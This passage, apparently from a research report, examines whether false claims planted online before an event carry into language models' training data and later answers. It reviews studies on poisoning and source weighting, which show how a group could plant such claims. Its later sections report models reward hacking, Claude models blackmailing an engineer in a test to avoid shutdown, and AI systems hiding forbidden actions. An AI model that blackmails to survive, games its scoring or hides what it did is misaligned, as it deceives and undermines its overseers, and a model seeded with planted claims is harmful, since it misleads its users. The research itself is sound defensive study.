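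The researchers also did not test whether later, truthful reporting would have removed the story. The number faded during a single run, without a second stage of accurate coverage. The nearest comparison is a separate set of models trained on corrected versions of the posts instead of the false ones. The claim of arson arrests appeared in three of their 36 answers, compared with 15 for the models trained on the false posts. However, these small models often gave the number of people charged as 14, so even accurate text did not reliably teach them the details.

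If real coverage works in a similar way, a model trained after the election might no longer repeat the group's invented figure for altered votes but still describe the machines as a known source of fraud. An audit that corrected only the figure might leave the broader accusation in place, just as the wording about arrests taught the false story even when the correct number appeared beside it.

Accurate information in the prompt had a more immediate effect. When Tian and Rizoiu included the correct legal categories in their questions about the fires, none of 12 answers from the models trained on the false posts mentioned arson arrests, though three still gave a wrong number of charges. In a small test, one of the corrected capital models scored 43 of 55 in the card game. Stating the true capital in the prompt raised its score to 55, while an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. Search could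 therefore override a planted claim without changing the weights, if it returned an accurate page. The researchers supplied the right information in both tests, but a chatbot searching for information about the counting machines on election night might find mostly the group's pages.

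## Whether training keeps track of dates and sources

Someone reading about the counting machines a year after the vote would probably discount a page from April, because its author could not have seen the count. They might also discount a page from an unknown website. A model could do the same only if its training text showed each page's date and publisher, and if that information made the text easier to predict. Training text often includes neither the date nor the publisher, so a model has to rely on indirect clues, some of which can favour a planted page.

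### Three kinds of date

A developer who wanted to separate pages written before an event from pages written after it could look for a date in three places.

| Date | Where it comes from | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Publication date | The page's address or code | When the publisher says the page appeared |
| Crawl date | The crawler's own record | That the page existed by then |
| Date in the text | The author's words | When the events described happened, or are due to happen |

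The publication date would be the most useful, but the publisher supplies it and can change it. The pipelines for four widely used corpora also do not extract it. The crawl date is harder to fake, and some corpora, such as FineWeb, store it beside each document. But a model trains only on the text, so it never processes the crawl date unless the developer adds it to the text. Dates written in the article itself usually stay in the text, though many articles say only "on Thursday" or "next month".

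A crawl date shows that a page existed by then, but not when it was written. If Common Crawl fetched a page in April, the page's author can't have known the result of a vote in October, but a page fetched in November may have been online since April. *SciTBERT* (2026), which describes a family of small models for scientific and technical text, takes the cautious approach of dating each document by the latest time someone could have written it. It trains one model for each year from 2013 to 2025 on the documents dated up to that year.

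Deduplication can destroy some of this evidence. The Olmo 3 team kept only the latest of several near-copies, so a page from April that was still online in November would carry a November date. A developer could tell that the page was older than the vote only by recording the first crawl in which its text appeared.

Even undated text contains faint traces of its period. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that the vocabulary, grammar, topics and length of documents in three corpora built from Common Crawl drift steadily over the years. A model could in principle learn to estimate a page's year from these traces, although the paper does not test this. The traces would be little use for telling April from October of the same year.

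### Old text in new crawls

Recent web crawls contain a lot of older writing. To measure the effect on models, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and tested how well each model predicted the text of each version. The month the model predicted best, with the lowest average perplexity, was its "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia, which could differ from the cutoff its developer had announced.

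Models trained on the Pile, an older open corpus, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the month of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. The RedPajama models trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but their effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Looking for the reason, Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the RedPajama data were versions from before 2023. Most of these came from Common Crawl, which had collected old copies of the articles from around the web.

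Deduplication missed many of these copies because they differed in trivial ways, sometimes only in their spacing or citation numbers. In one case, deduplication even made a model more out of date by moving its effective cutoff earlier. The Pile's makers had deliberately included their Wikipedia copy three times, and removing the extra copies gave the scattered older versions more influence.

This matters for pre-seeding even if nobody plants anything on Wikipedia. Suppose Wikipedia's article on the counting machines repeats the group's claim before the vote, and editors correct it afterwards. A developer who downloads the corrected article may still train a model on a larger number of old copies from other sites, and the model would then predict the old wording better than the corrected wording.

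The lag appears to be longer in newer models. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses perplexity to estimate a date for each model. The estimates fall six months before the cutoff for models trained on the Pile, but three to five years before it for most later models. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2, whose data runs to December 2023, the estimate is September 2018.

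Perplexity is only an indirect guide to what a model treats as current, though. The same paper also estimates each model's present from how the model associates years with verb tenses. For the smaller Olmo 2 model, perplexity gave October 2018, while verb tense gave 2023, the correct year. The tense method can also be wrong, and one version of it placed the larger model's present in January 2029.

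A more direct test is to ask models questions whose answers change over time. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia tables to write 20,148 questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared each model's answers with the correct ones for each year. Llama 2, with a training cutoff of September 2022, matched the 2019 answers best. ChatGPT and a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions also did better on earlier years, so ordinary post-training had not fixed the problem.

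Llama 2 had learned many of the newer answers but did not give them by default. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 questions that it already answered correctly at least some of the time, giving the answers for one target year. The fine-tuning text did not mention the year. Fine-tuning on answers for 2022 raised the model's score for that year by up to 62% on questions it had not trained on, and fine-tuning on answers for 2010 multiplied its score for 2010 by 2.8.

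A developer can therefore shift a finished model towards later knowledge with fairly little effort. It is less clear that this would help with a planted claim. The answers in this experiment had all been correct at some time, and the model only had to switch from one year's answer to another's. The planted claim that "the machines altered votes" was never correct, and the planted pages and the audits disagree about what happened on a single day, not about something that changed over time.

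Outsiders often can't tell whether a model's training data ends before or after an event. *LLMLagBench* (2025) points out that a single stated cutoff is hard to interpret because the examples and preferences used in post-training also contain knowledge from particular periods. Some developers state no cutoff date. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found no date on the page describing an instruction-trained Olmo 2 model, so it searched the model's pretraining corpus for the point where texts from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee stopped appearing.

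### Putting the date into the training text

The simplest remedy is to write the date at the start of each document. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, using news articles whose dates they took from the page's address or code. They argued that without dates, a model trained on conflicting statements about which team LeBron James plays for may respond by "averaging" them and give none of the answers much probability.

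Their models had to fill in missing names and dates in sentences. The ordinary model learned the probability of the missing words given the rest of the sentence, P(y | x). The dated model was also given a short label t, such as "year: 2014", and learned P(y | x, t). The researchers trained both on the same articles from 2010 to 2018 and tested them on facts that change over time. On a scale from 0 to 100, the label raised the score from 28.1 to 29.6 for those years and from 19.8 to 22.2 for 2019 and 2020, which the articles did not cover.

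The gains were small in models with 737 million parameters, though larger models benefited more. The labels also made updating easier. Dhingra and colleagues could train the model with date labels on new articles without damaging its older knowledge. It then did about as well as a model retrained from scratch, with one-thirtieth as many training steps.

A date is useful to a model only if it helps predict the text. Zhao and Zhu, whose models trained on invented biographies, express this benefit as a formula:

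R = MI(V; Y | I)

I identifies the fact (such as a particular person's employer), Y is the year, and V is the value (the employer's name). MI is mutual information, which here measures how much information the year adds about the value once the model has identified the fact. If R is close to zero, as it was for Zhao and Zhu's records in date order, the model can predict the value just as well without the year.

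For the counting machines, R could be fairly large in a shuffled corpus with dates. Pages from before the vote mostly say that the machines alter votes, and later pages mostly say that they counted correctly, so a date would help a model predict which account a page gives. The model would learn to associate each account with a period. But predicting the text does not by itself require the model to treat the later account as more accurate. Also, someone who asks whether the machines alter votes is unlikely to specify a year.

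Labels would also help least when the group's pages have the most influence. For the model with the July cutoff, every page predates the vote, so there is no later account to prefer. The October model has some later pages, but a label that gives only the year would not distinguish April from October. A yearly label would separate many of the later pages from the earlier ones only for the model trained a year later. By then, the planted pages make up only 1% of the writing about the machines.

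### Models for separate periods

Some researchers train separate models on text up to different dates instead of labelling the text. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes training first on text up to December 1999 and then on later text. The resulting ChronoGPT family has a version for the end of every year from 1999 to 2024, and a similar family called DatedGPT covers 2013 to 2024.

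*TiMoE* (2025) combines separate components, called experts, for different periods in one model. When a question comes with a date, the software switches off the experts for later periods. On its makers' own test of facts that change over time, the best versions were about 3% more accurate than other models of similar size.

All these designs stop a model from using information that is too new, but the problem with pre-seeded text is that it is too old. If someone asked a TiMoE model about the counting machines today, the model would have no later period to exclude, and the expert trained on the group's pages would remain active.

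Families of dated models could still help to detect a campaign. An auditor could compare the version from just before the pages appeared with the next one, both built by the same developer with the same method. That would remove much of the uncertainty in comparing two commercial models. But the ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models used in *Reading or Remembering?* have only about 1.5 billion parameters, and yearly versions are too far apart for a campaign that starts in April and a vote in October.

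Monthly data would suit this better. *TiC-LM* (2025) divides its training text by month, but according to Fabre and colleagues it mainly studies how to update a model without losing old knowledge. Fabre and colleagues had trouble doing this. When they combined the weights of their yearly models, the result was roughly an average of the models rather than the best of each. When they mixed text from 2020 into the last stage of training, the model improved on old facts in one of two tests and got worse on facts from 2021 to 2025. They concluded that future models need some explicit way to represent when their training text was written.

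### Forecasts and reports

Dhingra and colleagues define a date label as either the time when someone wrote a text or a time at which its claim holds true. These times are nearly the same for most news, but they differ for forecasts. All pre-seeded claims about what will happen in an event are forecasts, whatever their wording.

One example that Dhingra and colleagues print from their news collection is a 2017 forecast that an election "could hit euro", with the word "French" removed for the model to fill in. Another, from 2020, reports that Frank Lampard accused Liverpool of crossing a line. Both consist of a year and a sentence with a name or other word missing. Only the wording distinguishes the forecast from the report of something that had happened.

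Wording often helps distinguish a forecast from a report. "Will" and "could" mark a forecast, and the results on verb tense suggest that models learn which years go with which tenses. A model trained on enough later text might also learn that predictions often turn out wrong. But someone planting a page can avoid the future tense. "The machines alter votes," written in April before the count, still reads as a statement of fact a year later. Only the page's date would show that the writer had not seen the count, and the training text may not include it.

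None of the experiments with dated training described here had models separate forecasts from reports, or tested whether a failed forecast loses influence once the outcome is known. Researchers could test this fairly easily by training matching models on the same false claim about an event, worded as either a prediction or a report, with or without a date. They could then add accurate accounts of the outcome to the training data and compare the models' outputs.

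### How developers weight sources

Developers have more control over sources than over dates, because they decide which text to include and how often. The Pile, for example, favours Wikipedia, a trusted source, by including it three times. Modern pipelines mostly score the text itself rather than favouring sources by name. The classifiers that assign these scores usually learn from examples of good text, and Graf and colleagues note that typical standards are resemblance to Wikipedia and educational value.

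The choice of standard can change the result considerably. Fabre and colleagues used classifiers for seven kinds of text and added up their scores with different weights. Resemblance to books had a weight of 1, resemblance to Wikipedia or lifestyle writing 0.8, and resemblance to scientific or humanities writing 0.2. They kept pages with a total above 0.2, plus a random selection of others. Under these weights, a technical audit of the counting machines might score lower than a chatty article about the same machines.

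The Olmo 3 team repeated the best pages up to seven times, which gives those pages much more weight in training. But a classifier that selects pages for quality scores them by their text, without using the publisher's record of accuracy. The developer may therefore repeat a well-written planted article as readily as an accurate one.

These scores also apply to whole documents. Graf and colleagues point out that current pipelines do not separate an article from the comments below it, so a comment planted under a good news report can score higher because of the reporter's prose.

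Blocklists do take the publisher into account, and Olmo 3's pipeline includes lists of web addresses to exclude. But they miss copies of the same text on unlisted sites. RefinedWeb, the corpus behind the Falcon models, excluded every page at wikipedia.org because its developers planned to add a clean copy later. Cheng and colleagues still found Wikipedia articles throughout the corpus, copied from other sites. A Falcon model trained only on RefinedWeb was best at predicting versions of Wikipedia articles from around January 2020.

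Wikipedia is an easy source to filter, since it has a single well-known address and nobody was trying to hide its text. State propaganda also spreads through copies on other sites. Only 12% of the documents that matched official Chinese wording were on known government or news sites. A blocklist therefore removes a publisher's own pages more reliably than it removes the claims they contain.

### Learning which sources are reliable

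A model might learn to discount unreliable sources without the developer's help. If one site's claims keep agreeing with other text and another's keep conflicting with it, learning from the first site will improve the model's predictions more. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) tested whether models pick up on such differences.

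The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first stage, the model trained on questions and answers about the strings, such as "What did xyz do?" with the answer "queen", and on separate statements about who each string stood for. Each statement began with one of two random strings used as tags. The reliable tag marked statements that always matched the answers, and the unreliable tag marked statements that always contradicted them.

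In the second stage, the model trained on statements about new strings, with the same two tags but no questions or answers to show whether a statement was true. When the researchers then asked about the new strings, the model's answers relied more on statements with the reliable tag. If it had learned only facts in the first stage, it should have learned equally well from both tags. The difference between the tags was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly for the person's name. It first became noticeable in models with 1 billion parameters and increased with model size.

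This is the best evidence that ordinary training can teach a model to learn more from a source with a good record. That tendency would give some protection against a site that had published many false stories. But two of the other results are less reassuring.

In one variation, the researchers put the reliable tag on some false statements. When most statements with that tag were still true, the model absorbed the false ones more than it absorbed true statements with the unreliable tag, even though the questions and answers in the training data contradicted the false ones. If websites work like these tags, a planted story would have more influence in a respected newspaper or an encyclopedia than on the site that invented it.

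The researchers also tried a new tag, which the model had never seen. On questions asking directly for the name, the model did better with statements that had the new tag than with those that had the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues could not explain this, and the reliable tag had the larger effect when they combined the two stages into one. But the result gives no reason to expect that a model would discount the group's site merely for being new.

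The design also made the lesson unusually easy to learn, because every statement opened with its tag and, in the main experiment, the tags were perfectly consistent. The effect disappeared in the direct questions if the person's name came before the string that stood for it. Web pages, by contrast, identify their publishers in many ways, or not at all once the extraction software has removed the masthead.

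### Formal writing

When a page doesn't name its publisher, its style may still offer a hint. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and wrote conflicting biographies of them. (This is a different team from the one that counted state media articles in FineWeb.) A newspaper-style text might say that Olivia Hamilton was born in Nanjing in 2012, and a text in the style of a novel that she was born in Paris in 1803. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on five texts for each version and then checked which version it found more probable:

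Pr(A, B) = the share of test statements for which p(version from style A) > p(version from style B)

A score of 50% would mean that style made no difference.

| Styles compared (preferred style first) | Preference score |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Good spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |

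When the researchers wrote the test statements in the style of a novel, the model still favoured newspaper style over novels by about as much, so it was not just matching the style of the statements. Two Chinese models also favoured newspaper style over social media. Among Pythia models, the preference grew with size, reaching 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour these styles because formal text more often agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed the biographies to invented newspapers and controlled how many other texts supported each newspaper. When the two newspapers had equal support, the model favoured neither. When one had more support for some of the people, the model also favoured its version for other people, about whom there was no further evidence.

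A preference for formal writing is a weak defence against pre-seeding. Anyone can write in the style of a newspaper, and the score of 50.3% suggests that a planted article in that style would carry about as much weight as an auditor's technical report. It would carry more weight than a correction on social media or a voter's blog. If a developer has a language model rewrite pages before training, the stylistic clue could disappear.

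Agreement with other text is harder to imitate, but it favours accurate claims only if most of the other text is accurate. The group wrote three-quarters of the pages about the machines in the July model's data. A model that favours the majority will therefore favour the group's claims, and may also learn to treat the election office as the less reliable source. By the following October the proportions have reversed, so the same tendency works against the planted pages.

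### Sources named in the prompt

A model that searches the web has a much better view of its sources, because the results usually come with names attached. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or event and asked a question that the tables answered differently. They first gave no sources and then attributed each table to an invented source, such as a newspaper or a social media user. They measured a source's influence as the change in the model's probability for one of the answers:

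SP = P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

Every model favoured a table with a named source over one with none. Most ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. Most models rarely took the option to say the question couldn't be answered, although they had little basis for choosing.

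Repetition overturned this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues printed the social media user's table twice and the government's once, all 13 models favoured the social media version, even though both copies came from the same user. The average effect was 30 points, almost as large as the 34 points when two different users each supplied the same table. The effect was only six points when the researchers credited a single copy to both users. The models therefore responded mainly to repeated text, and much less to the number of people who agreed.

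Instructing models to weigh credibility and ignore simple repetition reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not restore their original ranking of sources. Combining fine-tuning with a similar instruction worked better. In one small model, this reduced the effect by up to 79% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference between sources.

This study's results don't apply directly to training, where a model never processes two conflicting pages side by side with their publishers' names. They are more relevant to election night, when a search about the counting machines might return five of the group's pages and one from the election office. The setting was also artificial, because the tables removed all differences of style, both answers were equally plausible, and the models had to choose without reasoning first. A current chatbot that reasons about its search results may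 do better, as Claude did when it noted that every report on the village of Volnoye came from Russian state media.

Schuster and colleagues also found that the source a model calls more credible is not always the one it favours when answering questions. When asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models showed stronger preferences than in their answers, usually in the same direction. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, the preference reversed. A developer who tests a model by asking which sources are reliable could therefore get a misleading result.

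### Web addresses and provenance checks

Developers could give models better information about sources by leaving each page's web address in the training text. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that places the address before each document for most of training and omits it at the end, so that the finished model works without one. The method was designed to make training more efficient, and models trained this way needed up to 33% less training to reach the same performance. Adding a suitable address to the prompt also improved their answers and made harmful ones less common.

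In principle, this would supply the tags that the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues relied on. A model could learn that pages from a court's web address usually agree with other text, and a developer could then favour that kind of source by putting a trustworthy address in the prompt. But the method's designers did not test it on false claims or study how it interacts with post-training, and in some experiments planted preferences faded during post-training.

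Labeling training texts may also have a drawback. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages, with and without labels describing each text. Models trained with labels were worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. This could matter for chatbots, because questions to them are often short. But artificial languages are very different from web pages, so the size of the effect in a real assistant is unknown.

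An address identifies only the site where the crawler found a text. A planted comment under a newspaper article would carry the newspaper's address, and a propaganda story copied by a local news site would carry that site's. Either way, a model that had learned to favour good addresses would be more susceptible to the claim than one trained without addresses. The group's own pages would have an address with no track record, but the experiments give little reason to think a model would discount them for that.

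Graf and colleagues propose three checks for developers' pipelines but have not tested any. Extraction software could remove comments or filter them separately from the article. Filters could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Developers could also compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag those where new comments have appeared. The last two would affect many harmless pages, because lively discussions also attract new comments. Nobody has measured how much good text a developer would lose.

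All three checks target comments, so none would catch a group that publishes on its own website. Comparing crawls could still help a developer date the group's text. The archive would show that all 300 of its pages existed before the vote, and the developer could label them as written beforehand or give them less weight on questions about the result. The same rule would apply to everything else from before October, including the election office's description of how the machines work, so the developer would also need a way to tell which pages made claims about a count that had not yet happened.

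## Whether framing planted in advance carries over to events it did not name

A page about the counting machines can affect what a model says about the October vote because the page and the user's question both mention the machines. A general claim, such as that blackouts in a certain country are always sabotage or that late results always mean fraud, doesn't mention any particular event.

Such an account can affect answers about a new blackout only if three things are true. The model has to learn the general account rather than just separate sentences. It has to apply that account to a blackout the pages never mentioned, even when a user asks only what caused it. And it has to keep applying the account after it encounters accurate reports of the blackout, whether in training or through search.

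Training on state media shifted a model's tone across many questions about Chinese politics, which is decent evidence that models can learn a general attitude. Models can also use what they have learned, since those in *Believe It or Not* applied implanted falsehoods in other tasks. The evidence on displacement is thin, and the most suggestive example is a bushfire story that lasted longer than the false number in it. Most of the relevant research is on whether a model applies a general account to something new. AI safety researchers did it mainly to find out whether text about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly.

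### Acting on facts that are not in the prompt

When a prompt tells a model to answer in German, the model can follow the instruction directly. If the instruction appeared only in a training document, the model has to connect that document with a prompt that does not mention it, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines this as a training document influencing a model's output even though the connection between the document and the prompt is not obvious and takes some understanding of both. The researchers worried that a model might learn about a safety test from published papers and use that knowledge to pass it.

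One experiment used seven invented chatbots. Some training documents stated that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and others stated that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the model how Latent AI's chatbot would reply to a question about the weather. The right reply was in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German and the training documents contained no examples of Pangolin's replies.

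GPT-3 failed almost completely when the documents repeated each description in the same words. When the researchers trained it on 300 different wordings of each description, it succeeded if the prompt named the chatbot and sometimes succeeded if the prompt named only the company. Larger models did better.

The gap between those two kinds of prompt matters for seeding. If the planted claim is "late results always mean fraud", a user who asks why a district's results were so late has already supplied the link, much as a prompt naming Pangolin did. But a model asked only who won the district would have to recall the delay itself before the claim became relevant. The failure with repeated wording also suggests that posting the same article on many sites may not work well. Even if some copies escaped deduplication, the model might learn to repeat the claim but not to apply it.

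GPT-3 is now a very old model, and the improvement with size suggests that current models do this more readily. Many current models also reason in writing before they answer, which Berglund and colleagues did not allow. The failures from 2023 are therefore weak evidence of what current models cannot do.

### Writing about AI, and the models trained on it

The best-studied case that earlier writing did not name is the language model itself. Novelists and researchers have written for decades about machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, but they could not name the models that would later be trained on their work. If this writing makes a new model more likely to behave that way, then their general account of machines has carried over to a case they did not foresee.

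To test this, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (*Alignment Pretraining*, 2026) trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each on about 550 billion tokens. One version was trained on ordinary text, mostly from the web, and another on that text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text with about 1% synthetic documents added, such as news articles, research papers and stories, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems acted badly in one version's documents and well in the other's.

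The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with a choice of two actions. One action was always misaligned, meaning it went against what the model's developers would want. In one scenario, the model could design its successor to be loyal to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. They drew 2,671 scenarios from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

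| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The textbook scenarios are the better test of whether an account carries over. On these, the documents about good behaviour worked just as well as they had on the article scenarios, while the documents about bad behaviour had no effect. Tice and colleagues point out that the positive documents often show an AI considering the bad action and rejecting it, which may teach a model more than a plain example would. It may also matter that the web already has plenty of text about misbehaving machines and little about well-behaved ones, so adding more of the first kind made little difference. That would fit the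 view that planted text works best on subjects where little else has been written.

Only one of these tests measures the effect of text that nobody placed on purpose. It used a model trained with most discussion of AI removed. Removing that text lowered misaligned choices by 14 and 18 points, so ordinary writing about AI does seem to influence models. But the team had to replace about 46 billion tokens, some nine times as many as they added to the other models in pretraining. They also removed both neutral and alarming discussion, so the drop may not be due to framing alone.

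The scenarios also resemble one another closely. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets, and each scenario offered a scrupulous action and a self-serving one. A model that had learned to pick the scrupulous-sounding option would score well on all of them, even if little else about it had changed.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addressed this problem by training a more capable model, about the size of o4-mini, on the same documents and testing it more widely. One copy trained on 230,000 of the positive documents, another on 230,000 of the negative ones (about 340 million tokens each), and a third on neither. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training, which might have hidden the effect.

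On the original scenarios, the three copies ranked as expected, though the gaps were smaller than before. On seven tests in ordinary chat, covering behaviour such as deceiving users and giving harmful advice, the copies trained on positive and negative documents mostly scored about the same. The exceptions were one test where the positive documents led to better behaviour and one where the negative documents did. When the three copies had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems they could pass only by cheating, they did not differ significantly on average.

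With either set of documents, the model also behaved at least as well in chat as the copy trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents made alignment more prominent for the model, whichever way the AI in them behaved. If political framing worked like this, many pages about election fraud might make a model more likely to mention fraud without making it more likely to state that fraud happened. That would still be of some use to a group that only wanted people to think of the vote as "controversial".

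The amount of text probably doesn't explain why OpenAI found a much smaller effect. When Tice and colleagues added only about 500 million tokens of positive documents in the last 1% of training, the model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, nearly as low as the 13.2% with ten times as much text spread throughout training. More likely, the effect weakens on questions that don't resemble the documents, or the long reasoning training overrode it.

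### From documents to different tasks

An older experiment did find effects on tasks that looked little like the documents. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues trained Anthropic models on generated text about Claude. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, or gaming the way its tasks are scored, and the other described a Claude that never did this. Both sets discussed the behaviour without demonstrating it.

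The researchers tested the models on tasks such as writing a persuasive review of a phone, where a model could exaggerate to seem impressive. The largest model cheated on 4.7% of tasks before this training, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second. A version of Claude Haiku changed in the same way. The first set also made Haiku more likely to give political answers that matched the user's stated politics, and the second made it less likely. However, one model in the series did not cheat more after training on the first set.

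Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, such as tampering with the code that graded the model's work. Some milder effects remained but were much weaker. Tice and colleagues also found that some effects lasted through post-training. Their model trained on documents about good behaviour still made far fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model (9% against 34% when the prompt asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant). However, their model trained on documents about bad behaviour made slightly fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one.

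An effect that post-training hides may return in later training. In an additional experiment, Hu and colleagues took models that had trained on the documents and then had enough ordinary chat training that they hardly ever reasoned about reward. They then trained these models in a simple environment that rewarded cheating. All of the models learned to cheat, but those that had trained on documents about a reward-hacking Claude reasoned about reward much more often.

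This is the most relevant result for pre-seeding, because a general account published in advance would have to affect how a model learns from later reports. A second team at Anthropic found a related effect in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026). Teaching models the content of the document describing how they should behave shaped how they generalised from later alignment training. However, both results concern training that rewards or demonstrates behaviour, which a news report does not do.

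### Stories that changed Claude's behaviour

The strongest evidence that documents can change behaviour in situations unlike those they describe comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Claude models were known to sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down, and the researchers were trying to fix this. They suspected that the models were treating the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as AI characters usually do in such stories.

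Researchers trained a model on generated documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AI characters who behave admirably. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. With this training, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

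A separate experiment used chats instead of documents. Misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1% after training on about 85 million tokens of examples in which the assistant resisted temptations much like those in the tests. The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of chats in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. The advice chats also improved scores on a broader audit, whereas the examples close to the tests had mostly improved behaviour on the tests.

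An early set of examples in which the assistant only avoided the bad action reduced misbehaviour to 15%, while a set in which it also explained its values reduced it to about 3%. A planted account of why blackouts happen is also an explanation, so it might carry over better than a series of unexplained false stories. This comparison is limited, though, because the examples were chats between a user and an assistant, and models learn differently from web pages.

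Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works at the same company, was less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Kutasov and colleagues had applied their methods to every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, so good results on the blackmail test did not end misbehaviour elsewhere.

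The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues themselves found that the obvious training data carried over badly, and they arrived at data that worked by trying many versions and measuring each. They also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude, so even its trained behaviour depended partly on the name. If the effects of careful training by a model's own developer are often narrow, an outsider's general account of blackouts may well not carry over to blackouts it did not describe.

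Developers can also work by trial and error, training a model on one set of documents, testing it, and trying again with a better set the same week. An outside publisher who wants to influence a commercial model has to wait months for its release, and then can't tell whether a change in its answers came from the planted pages.

### From a model's behaviour to outside events

These experiments show that documents can affect a model's response to a case they never mention. A framing of blackouts could therefore plausibly affect a model's answers about a new blackout. But none of the experiments tested a model's explanation of a news event, and there are several reasons the results may not transfer.

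A chatbot acts as an AI assistant in every conversation, so text about how AI assistants behave is always relevant to what it does next. An account of blackouts is relevant only when someone asks about a blackout, and the model must then treat the new blackout as the same kind of event for the account to carry over. Models without search apply older knowledge to new events, but they learned it from everything in their training data on the subject, not from one publisher's version.

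The developers in these studies also deliberately trained models on documents they had chosen, and they used a great many of them. Hu and colleagues call the volume of text a key limitation of their experiment. At 500 tokens a page, the 300 pages about counting machines would contain about 150,000 tokens. Hu and colleagues' smaller set was about 600 times as large, and the synthetic text that Tice and colleagues added to each model's training data was more than 36,000 times as large. Even the smallest set of stories that Kutasov and colleagues tested contained 14 million tokens. The 40,000 Pravda pages in Common Crawl might contain slightly more before filtering, but they cover all kinds of events instead of presenting one explanation.

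Some people have nevertheless applied the results to ordinary web pages. Soon after Hu and colleagues published their note, the Effective Altruism Forum post *consider keeping your threat models private* argued that describing AI threats on the public internet may make AI systems more likely to carry them out. The result from removing discussion of AI gives some support to this claim about such writing as a whole, but not about any single post. By the same reasoning, decades of one-sided coverage of a country's power cuts could influence a model, but one group's pages probably would not.

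In one respect, a framing of outside events might survive post-training better than a framing of AI. Developers put a lot of effort into training models not to deceive or blackmail people, and this seems to have removed most of the effect of the documents about bad behaviour. They have much less reason to train a model on who is to blame for blackouts, so post-training might not change a planted account of blackouts much, unless general training in even-handedness covers the subject.

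The experiments on AI behaviour provide almost no evidence on whether accurate reports displace a framing. They used fictional dilemmas, and no newspaper reports what a model should do in one, so nothing in the tests contradicted what the models had learned. After a blackout, though, engineers usually establish a cause, and a model that finds their report can weigh its specific findings against the general account. In a very small test, correct facts in the prompt kept the arson story out of a model's answers about the bushfires.

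A planted framing would therefore have the best chance in the hours or days before anyone knows the cause. Accurate reports then say only that an investigation has begun, so a model that has learned to expect sabotage could suggest it as a likely explanation without contradicting them. The model might also accept a specific false story more easily, since researchers find it easier to implant claims that are plausible given what a model has already learned. To test this, researchers could train two models on opposite general accounts of blackouts, give both the same early reports of a new one, and compare the causes the models suggest before and after adding the engineers' findings.
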